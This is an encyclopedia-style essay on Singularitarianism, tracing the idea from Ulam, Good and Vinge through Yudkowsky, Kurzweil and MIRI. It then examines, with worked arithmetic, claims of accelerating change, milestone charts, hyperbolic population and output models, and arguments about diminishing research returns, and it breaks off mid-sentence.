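# Singularitarianism: accelerating change, human agency and the direction of history

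## What Singularitarianism is and where it came from

Singularitarianism is the view that technology is leading humanity towards the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and that people should act to bring this about or to steer it. The name comes from "the Singularity", the expected point at which such intelligence, or very fast technological change, transforms human life. Writers disagree about whether the intelligence or the speed of change defines the Singularity, and this disagreement causes much of the confusion in the subject.

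Singularitarianism consists of three claims: the rate of technological change rises over time, history follows a pattern, and people can influence what comes next. The first two are explicit in the movement's writings. The third is partly an interpretation, because some of the same writers call the Singularity inevitable, and the influence they have in mind is often limited to making it come sooner or making it safer.

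Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence is an intelligence far more capable than any human in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines, and it is one way AGI could lead to superintelligence. A person can expect AGI but doubt that superintelligence will follow, or expect superintelligence to arrive slowly, without an intelligence explosion.

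### From von Neumann to Vinge

After the mathematician John von Neumann died in 1957, his friend Stanisław Ulam wrote a memorial, *John von Neumann* (1958). In it he recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, without mentioning intelligent machines, and did not record which of the two men used the phrase.

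Another mathematician, the Briton Irving John Good, turned to machines in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the idea to this paper. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

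Good's argument assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier to reach, which he did not show. It does not depend on a curve of accelerating change or a theory of history. Researchers who use the term "intelligence explosion" today tend to ask which part of AI development could form a feedback loop. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a loop in which AI improves AI software, one in which it improves chip technology, and one in which it expands chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training new models, while expanding chip production requires building new factories. An explosion might run on software alone, on software and chip technology together, or on all three.

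Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the event its name. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni*. In it he wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. This comparison is the basis of what others later called his "event horizon" idea, that humans cannot predict what happens after minds greater than theirs exist. In a 2001 interview Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982.

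A decade after the *Omni* piece, Vinge (1993) made the case at length in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers might "wake up"; large networks might do so together with their users; the link between person and computer might become so close that the user counted as superhuman; or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. He expected one of these to succeed within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

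Vinge had read Ulam's memorial and thought that von Neumann meant ordinary progress going very fast. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. So the word already had two senses in 1993, very fast progress and superhuman intelligence, and it has kept both. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum close to the movement, at one stage defined the Singularity as a term with several meanings, from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

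### From a word to a movement

The Extropians were the first to take up Vinge's idea as a cause. They were a branch of transhumanism, the philosophy that favours using science and technology to take intelligent life beyond its present human limits. One of them, Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a Singularity. The term was slow to catch on. Ten years later, More (2001), the philosopher who led the Extropy Institute, circulated an update of the group's glossary. It had an entry for "Singularity" that named Vinge, but "Singularitarian" was among the obvious terms More had not yet tried to add.

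By then Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, had taken over the word. By his own account, preserved in an Alignment Forum wiki entry, he decided to build a Singularitarian movement, asked Plus for ownership of the term and got it. Until then the term had covered anybody who argued that advancing technology would bring about a Singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", meaning someone who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about.

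Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity, and a note he later added dates the creation of the Singularity Institute to July 2000. Brian and Sabine Atkins funded the institute, which aimed to speed up the development of AI. Yudkowsky had assumed that a superintelligence would be benevolent, but less than a year later he had begun to doubt this, and he turned from how to build powerful AI to how to build "friendly" AI. Worley, in *Singularitarian FAQ*, an early guide for newcomers, put the chances of a Singularity going wrong as high for the time being, but still wanted it "as soon as possible and as safely as possible", arguing that every delay costs lives.

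The Institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and the next year began a series of public conferences, the Singularity Summits, at first with Stanford University and with money from the investor Peter Thiel. But Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the idea famous, and Time magazine reported that it became a best seller. Kurzweil, an inventor who had built the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind, had already described a coming merger of human and machine intelligence in *The Singularity* (Kurzweil, 2001).

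In the book's opening chapter, the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), Kurzweil redefined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". The definition again includes speed, although superhuman intelligence remains a large part of what he expects. He also redefined a Singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, which doesn't require activism. Kurzweil disliked what he and More called "passive Singularitarianism", but his definition doesn't exclude it.

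Both usages continued after 2005, but Kurzweil's reached far more people. Singularity University opened in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, with NASA's support, to prepare future leaders for accelerating change. In December 2012 it bought the Singularity Institute's name, web domain and Summit. A month later the Institute, which had organised the activist movement, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

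MIRI has since moved far from its founding purpose. By 2024 it had concluded that further AI development would by default lead to human extinction, and was calling for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made this case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Three schools under one name

In a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which then had a different name, Yudkowsky complained that people were mixing up different theories of the Singularity, and he sorted them into three schools. Each school has a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

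Kurzweil's accelerating change school holds that technological change feeds on itself, so people who judge by their own past will underestimate future change. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

Vinge's event horizon school starts from the fact that human brains have produced all progress so far. The school holds that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, the future also becomes absolutely unpredictable. A person has to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move, and the same should hold for any decision by a superhuman mind.

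Yudkowsky placed himself and Good in the intelligence explosion school. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can in turn raise intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. The strong claim requires each improvement in intelligence to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each fission in a supercritical mass of uranium triggers more than one other. If each improvement triggered only half of another on average, the series ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on would add up to a single extra improvement, and the process would die out. If the average is above one, the process grows until it meets a physical limit.

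The three core claims are compatible, and Yudkowsky thought that they support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the computers of 2099. She is predicting the work of minds that, on the strong event horizon view, nobody can predict. She is also assuming that these minds will improve computers at the pace of human engineers, whereas on the strong explosion view they would think at the speed of transistors and improve computers faster than Moore's law predicts. Yudkowsky gave only this example, but the strong event horizon and explosion views also conflict with each other, because anyone who forecasts a rapid climb to superintelligence is forecasting what smarter-than-human minds will do.

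Whether someone counts as believing in the Singularity depends on the definition. Take an engineer who expects computing to keep getting cheaper at a steady exponential rate until 2100, and life by then to be very different but broadly predictable from that trend. She accepts accelerating change in its strong form and denies any unpredictable break. She may well believe in the Singularity by Kurzweil's definition, but she does not by Vinge's unless the trend leads to superhuman minds. In that case, she needs to explain how she can predict what happens after they appear.

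Yudkowsky objected to definitions of the Singularity that contain no argument. An old Extropian FAQ, for example, had defined it as the time when technological development is at its fastest, just before it begins to slow. Such a moment might well occur, but he found no premises or consequences in the definition, and so nothing to dispute.

### Believing, wanting and working

Definitions of a Singularitarian also differ over whether a person must believe that a Singularity will happen, want it to happen or work for it. Plus's definition requires only belief. A 2009 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) quotes a leading advocate who describes the belief as being that the Singularity is "possible and desirable", which includes wanting it. Yudkowsky's definition also requires working for it. Worley said explicitly that a person can think the Singularity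 will occur without being a Singularitarian.

Many people have been in that position. In a passage the IEET essay also quotes, the organisers of the Singularity Summit acknowledged that some people work to hasten the Singularity while others think it dangerous, undesirable or unlikely. Vinge was convinced that the Singularity would come if it was possible, but he listed human extinction among the outcomes and admitted that he would sometimes rather contemplate the Singularity from a thousand years away than from twenty. The clearest example is MIRI, whose leaders still believe that machines can far surpass people but now work to stop anyone from building them. Whether Yudkowsky is still a Singularitarian by his own definition is debatable, since the *Principles* allowed a person to favour only a particular kind of Singularity.

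### The label fades and the word returns

The evidence that the label declined is anecdotal but consistent. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that those who kept to the original activist sense call themselves "Elder Singularitarians". One copy of the LessWrong entry on Singularitarianism gives its last update as 31 January 2013, the month the Institute changed its name. In *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, Cannon (2016), a transhumanist who enthusiastically cites Moore's law, was tired of the assumption that this made one a Singularitarian. A later book, Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, tried to rescue the subject by defining the Singularity as the emergence of AGI and the resulting transformation. According to its preface, discussion of the topic often meets with scorn.

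In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began using the older term "singularity" again. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collected their remarks. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, spoke of "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Sam Altman of OpenAI told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk had been making the same argument since January. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential", a phrase that fits the accelerating change school.

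They had reason to be excited. AI models were starting to automate research, and OpenAI reported that its new model, Astra, had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. But Axios described the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is only the very start of Good's loop, and reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Vinge meant a later stage, when nobody could say with much confidence what would come next.

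## What the claim of accelerating change says

The claim of accelerating change is that the rate of technological change rises over time. Technology could keep improving without accelerating, just as a railway company that lays 100 miles of track every year expands its network at a constant rate.

Acceleration has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, each year's gain is larger than the last. Steady growth of 2% a year fits this sense, because each year the 2% applies to a larger amount. In the strong sense, the percentage also rises, say from 2% to 3% to 4%.

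The claim also needs a quantity that accelerates. Writers have proposed computing power per dollar, the number of important inventions, economic output, and "progress" as a whole. The LessWrong wiki, for example, counts more technological revolutions in the last 200 years than in the previous 20,000. Anyone can calculate computing power per dollar from a machine's speed and price, but the most striking conclusions are about progress, which has no agreed unit.

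### Henry Adams and the coal curve

The American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration half a century before Ulam wrote his memorial of von Neumann. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind forecasts of AI, treats him as an overlooked forerunner of Singularitarianism.

Adams chose coal as his measure of social movement. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he estimated that the useful power people got from the world's coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold rise. By 1900 each ton gave three to four times the power it had given sixty years earlier, so the tonnage needed to grow only 16- to 21-fold. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for every decade back to 1835. This gave 234 horsepower, which he considered accurate enough.

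A constant doubling time is acceleration only in the weak sense. Adams had measured a steady doubling, and he reached the strong sense by assuming that doubling had been slower in earlier periods, for which he had no statistics. He supposed that it had taken 25 or perhaps 50 years in the eighteenth century, and extended that rate back to 1400, remarking that "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He then applied the argument to science and the mind, and predicted that every American living in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

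Five years later, Adams proposed a formula for the speed of thought in an essay printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided history into phases, modelled on ice, water and steam, and supposed that the average motion of thought in each phase was the square of that in the phase before. Starting from an arbitrary 6, this gives 36 and then 1,296, which he assigned to the "mechanical" phase of 1600 to 1900. The twentieth century then gets 1,296 squared, or about 1.7 million, which he called equivalent to "a straight line to infinity".

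The phases also shorten, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. If the mechanical phase lasted 300 years, an "electric" phase would last about 17 and an "ethereal" one about four, and thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran for another century, the date would be about 2025. Fisher and Severini report that Adams predicted progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025, but this merges two results. Adams used the phrase for the twentieth century as a whole, and thought an indefinitely long standstill might follow the final date.

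No data could fix this arithmetic, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60 months, or five years. If Adams had counted in months, his electric phase would have ended in 1905. The values have a similar problem, because if the first phase is worth 1 instead of 6, thought never speeds up. Adams offered the scheme as an experiment for physicists to correct, but they could not do so without first finding a unit for thought.

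### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, had better data, mostly on computers. His law starts from a single technology, or "paradigm", such as making chips faster by shrinking their transistors. Its performance follows an S-curve, which in its simplest form obeys

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

where x is performance, r the initial growth rate and K the limit. While x is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K the bracket approaches zero and growth stops.

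When one paradigm nears its limit, another replaces it and growth resumes. Kurzweil counted five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century by speed per $1,000, a measure he preferred to the number of transistors because it also captures improvements in design. By his figures, growth accelerated in the strong sense, because the time speed per dollar took to double fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote.

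Whether a succession of S-curves produces exponential growth depends on how soon each technology is replaced and how much better its replacement is. Suppose every technology multiplies performance by ten before it levels off. If each lasts ten years, performance rises a thousandfold every thirty years, which is exponential growth. If each lasts twice as long as its predecessor, the first thousandfold takes 70 years and growth keeps slowing. If each lasts half as long, the periods of 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on add up to 20, and performance passes every finite limit within 20 years.

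Kurzweil expects timely replacements because of feedback, in which engineers use the best products of one stage to build the next, as when they design chips on computers. Critics answer that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as when a rabbit population has filled its new habitat. Kurzweil replied that technology draws on "relatively unbounded" resources, namely its own improving tools and the variety supplied by human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepted that matter and energy set a final limit to computing, but expected nobody to approach it this century. His argument is a fair reason to expect some successor to each technology, but it doesn't show that the successor will arrive on schedule.

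He also turned the feedback into a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so dW/dt = cW, which gives exponential growth. Kurzweil then added that as computers become more useful, people spend more on them. If spending grows exponentially at a rate g, the equation becomes

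dW/dt = ce^(gt)W

and the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil called this "double" exponential growth. The solution he printed is wrong, since it simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², for which the growth rate rises only in a straight line. But the curve he fitted to the 49 machines is a true double exponential, with a doubling time that falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 in 2000. The more serious weakness is the constant c. It means that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people have already discovered.

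Kurzweil thought most people miss all this because they hold an "intuitive linear" view of the future. A short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, so they assume the pace of the last few years will continue. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives the example of biochemists in 1990 who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen. The job would take 10,000 years at a constant pace, but only fourteen if the amount transcribed doubled each year. The project did finish on time, but transcribing a genome has a fixed size and an obvious unit, which makes it an easy case for his argument.

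### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The word "singularity" suggests a curve that shoots up to infinity, but AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, notes that different versions of the idea have stressed exponential, double-exponential or even hyperbolic growth. Only hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. The differences are easiest to see from a common start of x = 1 and a rate of 0.02 a year:

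- Linear growth adds a fixed amount each year: dx/dt = 0.02, so x = 1 + 0.02t.
- Exponential growth adds a fixed percentage: dx/dt = 0.02x, so x = e^(0.02t).
- Hyperbolic growth adds a percentage that rises with size: dx/dt = 0.02x², so x = 1/(1 − 0.02t).

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 40 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 49 | 1.98 | 2.7 | 50 |
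| 50 | 2 | 2.7 | infinite |

For the first decade or two, the three are hard to tell apart. But the hyperbolic quantity takes 25 years to double, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, and these periods add up to 50 years. At year 50 the formula divides by zero. The formula must fail before then, because no physical quantity becomes infinite.

An exponential never reaches such a point, because e^(0.02t) and its slope are finite however large t is. The AI researcher Walsh made this his first "quibble" with the idea in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), and observed that many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth. Kurzweil agrees about the mathematics. He wrote that growth rates would stay finite and only look like a rupture to people who had not enhanced their minds. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, instead identifies the function that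 goes to infinity as "the rate of progress itself".

Even faster-than-exponential growth may not produce a singularity. In CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a Princeton University blog post, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that a singularity requires the doubling time to shrink to zero. In Kurzweil's double exponential, the doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Felten also thought that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run.

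An exponential curve also has no special date. The position of the "knee of the curve", where Kurzweil says the trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive, depends on where the graph ends. On a graph of steady exponential growth that ends in 1990, the bend appears in the 1980s. Extending the graph to 2020 moves the bend to the 2010s. To date the Singularity, Kurzweil therefore needs something besides the curve, such as a comparison between machines and human brains.

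Walsh also quibbled that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale of measurement, because an exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a chess program gains 50 rating points whenever its computer doubles in speed, and the speed doubles every year. Computing power then grows exponentially while the rating rises by a steady 50 points a year. Both descriptions are correct, so whether chess programs are accelerating depends on which quantity one cares about.

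### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known number is his estimate that the twenty-first century would bring "on the order of twenty thousand years of progress" overall, at the rate of the year 2000. He based this on his estimate that the "paradigm-shift rate", the pace at which people adopt fundamentally new technical methods, doubles every decade. He distinguished this rate from the power of information technology, which he thought was doubling about every year.

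A simple sum reproduces the figure. Count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade runs at twice the rate of 2000 and brings 20 years of progress, the next brings 40, and the tenth brings 10,240:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

This overstates the total, since the rate reaches its new level only at the end of each decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is the integral of 2^(t/10) over the century, which is (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years. Kurzweil seems to use the same shortcut when he claims that a century of progress would take only 25 years. At end-of-decade rates, two and a half decades give 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years of progress, whereas smooth growth takes 30 years to produce the same amount.

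The total depends far more on the doubling time than on the choice between 14,800 and 20,460. If the rate doubles every 15 years, smooth growth gives about 2,200 years of progress in the century. If it doubles every 20, the total is about 900, and if the rate never rises, the total is 100. The total also depends on how long the doubling continues. In the sum above, half of the progress comes in the 2090s. If the rate doubled every decade until 2050 and then stayed constant, the century would bring only about 2,000 years of progress.

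The result depends on the ten-year doubling, which is much harder to check than the doubling of computing power. A researcher would have to decide which changes count as paradigm shifts and whether the World Wide Web counts for as much as the steam engine. Kurzweil's evidence includes lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, in which the gaps between events get shorter. Even if the gaps really are shrinking, the claim that this century will bring 20,000 years of progress assumes that each shift is worth about as much as the ones before it.

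### Acceleration without an explosion

Kurzweil treats accelerating change and the intelligence explosion as parts of one process. He argues that unenhanced humans will eventually think too slowly to sustain the rising pace, and that machine intelligence will then take over and improve its own design in ever faster cycles. He regards this as a continuation of the same curve.

The Extropian philosopher Max More wants to separate accelerating change from an intelligence explosion. In "The Non-Singular Singularity", published in his newsletter *Extropic Thoughts* in August 2025, he asks whether to expect an intelligence explosion once AGI exists, and whether people can do anything to avoid one while keeping accelerating change. The answer matters to anyone who wants faster progress in medicine and energy but fears runaway AI.

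The separation is logically sound. If human researchers work faster each decade because they have better instruments and bigger budgets, change accelerates without any machine redesigning itself. Technology could also advance at a constant pace for a century until a laboratory built a machine that could improve itself. Trends in computing prices are therefore poor evidence for or against an intelligence explosion. In the comments under the post, someone who appears to be More conceded that overall technological change is hard to quantify and that recent decades give little support to a smooth exponential, but added that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend instead.

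It is less clear whether people could in practice speed up progress without causing an intelligence explosion, because an AI that speeds up research in general can also speed up research on AI. Under the test in Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an explosion requires each improvement to trigger more than one other on average. If each improvement triggers only 0.9 others on average, the total is still ten times what human researchers achieve alone. Progress could therefore become much faster without an explosion, but the greatest gains lie just below the threshold, and someone would have to know where it is and be able to stop there.

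## Whether the record shows acceleration

Whether there is acceleration depends on the record used, because growth in one quantity, such as computing per dollar, is weak evidence about growth in another, such as economic output. Lists of great events cover the longest period, and Kurzweil relies on them when he extends his law beyond computers to all of history.

### Charts of milestones

For *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of key events. The horizontal axis of his chart shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with gaps of a billion years between the earliest events and a few decades between the most recent.

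Much of the data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who became Kurzweil's most persistent critic. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, describes how he took events from thirteen sources and averaged the dates of those that clustered together. This gave him 28 "canonical" milestones, of which these are the last eight:

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next |
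|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 |
| Democracy, city-states, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 |
| Fall of Rome, zero and decimals | 1,440 | 901 |
| Renaissance, New World, scientific method | 539 | 316 |
| Industrial and political revolutions | 223 | 123 |
| Modern physics, electricity, car | 100 | 50 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | |

The gaps shrink, but in each of the first six rows the gap is also between two-fifths and two-thirds of the event's age. Selective memory could produce that pattern without any acceleration. Suppose great events happen at a constant rate, but a historian remembers only one from 1,600 years ago, one from 800 years ago, and others from 400, 200, 100 and 50 years ago. The gaps halve each time and seem to close in on the historian's own day, just as they would have seemed to close in on 1500 for a historian with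 the same habits writing then.

Modis raised this objection against his own data in 2012. Someone had told him to add Facebook to the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone a thousand years from now would know what either was. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) answers that people are unlikely to forget the very greatest events, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too recent for people to have forgotten any milestone.

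This deals with the forgetting of older events, but not with the finer detail in which recent ones are listed. One of his milestones covers the Renaissance, the discovery of the New World and the scientific method, which took centuries, while the transistor and the internet, less than fifty years apart, belong to separate milestones. Someone who divided the years from 1450 to 1700 as finely would find shorter gaps between milestones in that period and less acceleration since.

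The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev thinks the pattern is real. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, he fitted hyperbolic curves to Kurzweil's series and to a similar one that the physicist Alexander Panov compiled independently. The curve for Panov's series fits almost perfectly and reaches infinity around 2027. Two independent lists are stronger evidence than one, but both compilers looked back from about the same date. The forgetful historian's events also lie on a hyperbola, because their frequency is inversely proportional to how long before the date of writing they happened. On a scale of billions of years, a singularity in 2027 is hard to distinguish from one at the date of writing.

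Even if the fit is sound, it doesn't support Kurzweil's forecast. Korotayev sees no reason to expect technological development to become many orders of magnitude faster near the singular date. He thinks the date more likely marks an inflection point, after which the pace of change slowly declines.

### Population and output

Population has an obvious unit. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula in *Science* that fitted estimates of world population going back almost two thousand years:

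N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026. It reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, which the authors called "Doomsday". That day has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. As *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* notes, population growth left its hyperbolic path in the mid-1960s. For 2020 the formula gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the true number.

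The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the earlier growth in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, everyone can use an idea once someone has had it, and better technology feeds more people. Population's percentage growth rate should then rise in proportion to its size, and Kremer found that it did for most of the period from one million BC until recent times. His comparison of regions that rising seas cut off from one another after the last ice age also supports the mechanism, without relying on the shape of a curve. By 1500 the largest region, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size.

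Studies of economic output find a similar pattern. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, and its median path reached infinity in 2047. Roodman didn't take the date literally, and world output has for decades grown more slowly than his model predicts. The early data are also poor. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, so economic historians multiply estimated population by an assumed income close to subsistence. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued that such data fit another account about equally well, in which growth was slow for thousands of years and then jumped with the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, a smooth curve fitted to the data is a poor guide to any future acceleration.

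Some of the apparent successes are luck. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) cites an estimate that put the singularity of income per person in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008, and treats the match as a coincidence. The same work notes that the infinity disappears if growth happens in steps. A hyperbolic quantity that starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year at first becomes infinite in year 50 if it grows continuously. If it grows once a year instead, it reaches only 18 by then, but it passes 20 billion in year 58. Growth in steps can still be explosive, so the important question is whether the percentage keeps rising, and for population it stopped rising sixty years ago.

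### Kurzweil against Modis

Modis and Kurzweil agree that the milestones have been coming faster. According to Fisher and Severini, their long dispute is almost entirely about whether human progress follows an exponential curve or is in the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off.

Early data cannot settle this. Compare an exponential that doubles every period with an S-curve that has the same starting point and initial growth rate but a limit of 1,000:

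| Periods | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five periods the two curves differ by 3%, far less than the uncertainty in dating the Renaissance. With a limit of one million, the S-curve would still reach 1,023 after ten periods. A forecaster who sees only the early part of the curve can therefore fit almost any limit to it, so even an excellent fit is no evidence for the limit chosen.

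Modis believes he has data from the middle of the S-curve. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all his milestones are equally important, the complexity each adds is one divided by the gap that follows it. So he never measures complexity separately, and his graph shows how often milestones occur. When he fitted an exponential and an S-curve to 27 of these values, they fit about equally well except at the last point, where the exponential was too high. The S-curve was then 50.1% of the way to its limit.

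The exponential fit put the next five milestones after the internet in 1995 at 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. The S-curve fit put the next two at 2033 and 2078. In his 2024 paper, Modis counted no new milestones and concluded that he had been right. A year later he decided that AI had become a milestone in 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. He refitted the S-curve and now expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052, with longer gaps after that.

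AI arrived 28 years after the previous milestone, about midway between the 14 years the exponential predicted and the 38 the S-curve predicted, so its timing doesn't favour either man. The wait was shorter than the previous gap of 45 years, so by Modis's own count the milestones were still getting closer together. This result depends on his judgement that AI qualifies as a milestone and that nothing between 1995 and 2023 does.

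Modis also makes a causal argument that societies rein in runaway trends, as they did with road deaths. This is a reason to expect some limit, but it is hard to estimate where that limit lies. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to American internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put it at around 92% today and still rising. Modis presented his figure as notional, and he was right that growth would slow, but the share of people he expected to stay offline was more than three times the actual share. Internet use was also an easy case because a share of the population cannot exceed 100%, whereas nobody knows the maximum for technology as a whole, or whether it has one.

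### The rising cost of ideas

A different approach is to ask how much research it takes to keep progress going. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth in the whole American economy and in particular fields, such as computer chips, crops and medicine. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. It then divides growth by the number of researchers to get research productivity, the growth each researcher produces.

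"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity had fallen in almost every case it examined. In the American economy as a whole, research productivity had halved about every 13 years. It had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s while research effort had risen 23-fold, so growth was a little over half as fast as it had been then. The number of transistors on a chip had kept growing by about 35% a year, but holding that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

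Fisher and Severini contrast this halving with the doubling that believers in a coming transformation would expect. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Kurzweil's claim is about total progress, not progress per researcher. Moore's law, for example, continued for decades while research productivity fell sharply. But the finding does undermine Kurzweil's use of a constant c in his model of growing knowledge, because later discoveries take more work. For progress to accelerate, research effort has to grow faster than ideas get harder to find. The number of human researchers cannot grow 18-fold every few decades forever, but the number of AI systems doing research perhaps could. This is why the same data worry sceptics and encourage people who expect AI to automate research.

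In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the premise that a self-improving AI would keep becoming more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it far surpassed humans. Thorstad argues that this extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, whereas the evidence suggests diminishing returns. Good ideas get harder to find, the slowest step in a process limits the rest, and chips face physical limits. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing has produced only roughly linear gains in performance.

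Walsh's quibble about scales of measurement could be raised against the point about chess, but the rest of the case is harder to dismiss. Walsh also quotes a related argument from Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that a deeper understanding of a natural system takes more and more specialised knowledge, and called this the "complexity brake". Thorstad and Allen don't show that this growing difficulty outweighs the gains from each improvement, but they do show that defenders of an intelligence explosion have to compare the two and can't assume that each improvement makes the next one as easy.

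Fisher and Severini turn that comparison into a simple model. A bottleneck is a problem in one sector that holds back progress in the sectors that depend on it, as poor batteries hold back electric aircraft. The model has three cases:

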